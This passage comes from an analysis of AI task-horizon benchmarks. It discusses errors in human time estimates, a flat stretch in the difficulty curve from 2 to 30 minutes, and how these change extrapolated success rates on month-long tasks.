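If Barry is right that this spread includes errors in the estimated human times, some of Moss's unusually easy long tasks may be shorter than their recorded length. An agent that passes a "month-long" task eight times out of eight may be dependable on that kind of month-long work, or the task may really take people a week, and the repeated runs can't show which. To the extent that timing errors produced the curve's easy tasks, a user who knows from experience that a job takes a month should expect a lower success rate than the curve gives.

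### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

All of these calculations use one slope β for all task lengths. But the difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted in October is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, and is a straight line in log time only outside that range. Improving an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

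METR's tasks span about 16.7 doublings in length, from one second to 30 hours, and the flat stretch covers 3.9 of them. If difficulty didn't rise at all over that stretch, the slope elsewhere would have to be roughly 1.3 times the overall slope to cover the same total range of difficulty. An overall β of 0.8 would then become about 1.04 for tasks of several hours, and the example agent's success rate on month-long tasks would fall from 10.8% to about 6%.

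That is probably the largest correction the flat stretch could justify. Nguyen and Fithian found that the new curves fit better mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the new curves and the straight-line fit nearly coincide, because those AIs pass most tasks in the flat stretch.

The flat stretch also complicates the idea of a hazard that rises throughout a task. In Zhao's model, success can stay level between 2 and 30 minutes only if the hazard drops nearly to zero during that time, and it would then have to climb again. It seems more likely that METR's half-hour tasks are of an easier kind than its two-minute ones, which would mean that the distribution of difficulty changes with length, contrary to one of Zhao's assumptions. Zhao's results for TH1.0 and TH1.1 changed little when he kept only tasks of at least 8 minutes, but that cut removes only about half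 of the flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the straight line, and they illustrate this with a hypothetical curve beyond one day. If difficulty stopped rising at 30 hours, the example agent would succeed on 32% of month-long tasks, the same as at 30 hours. If difficulty rose twice as fast after 30 hours, it would succeed on 3%.
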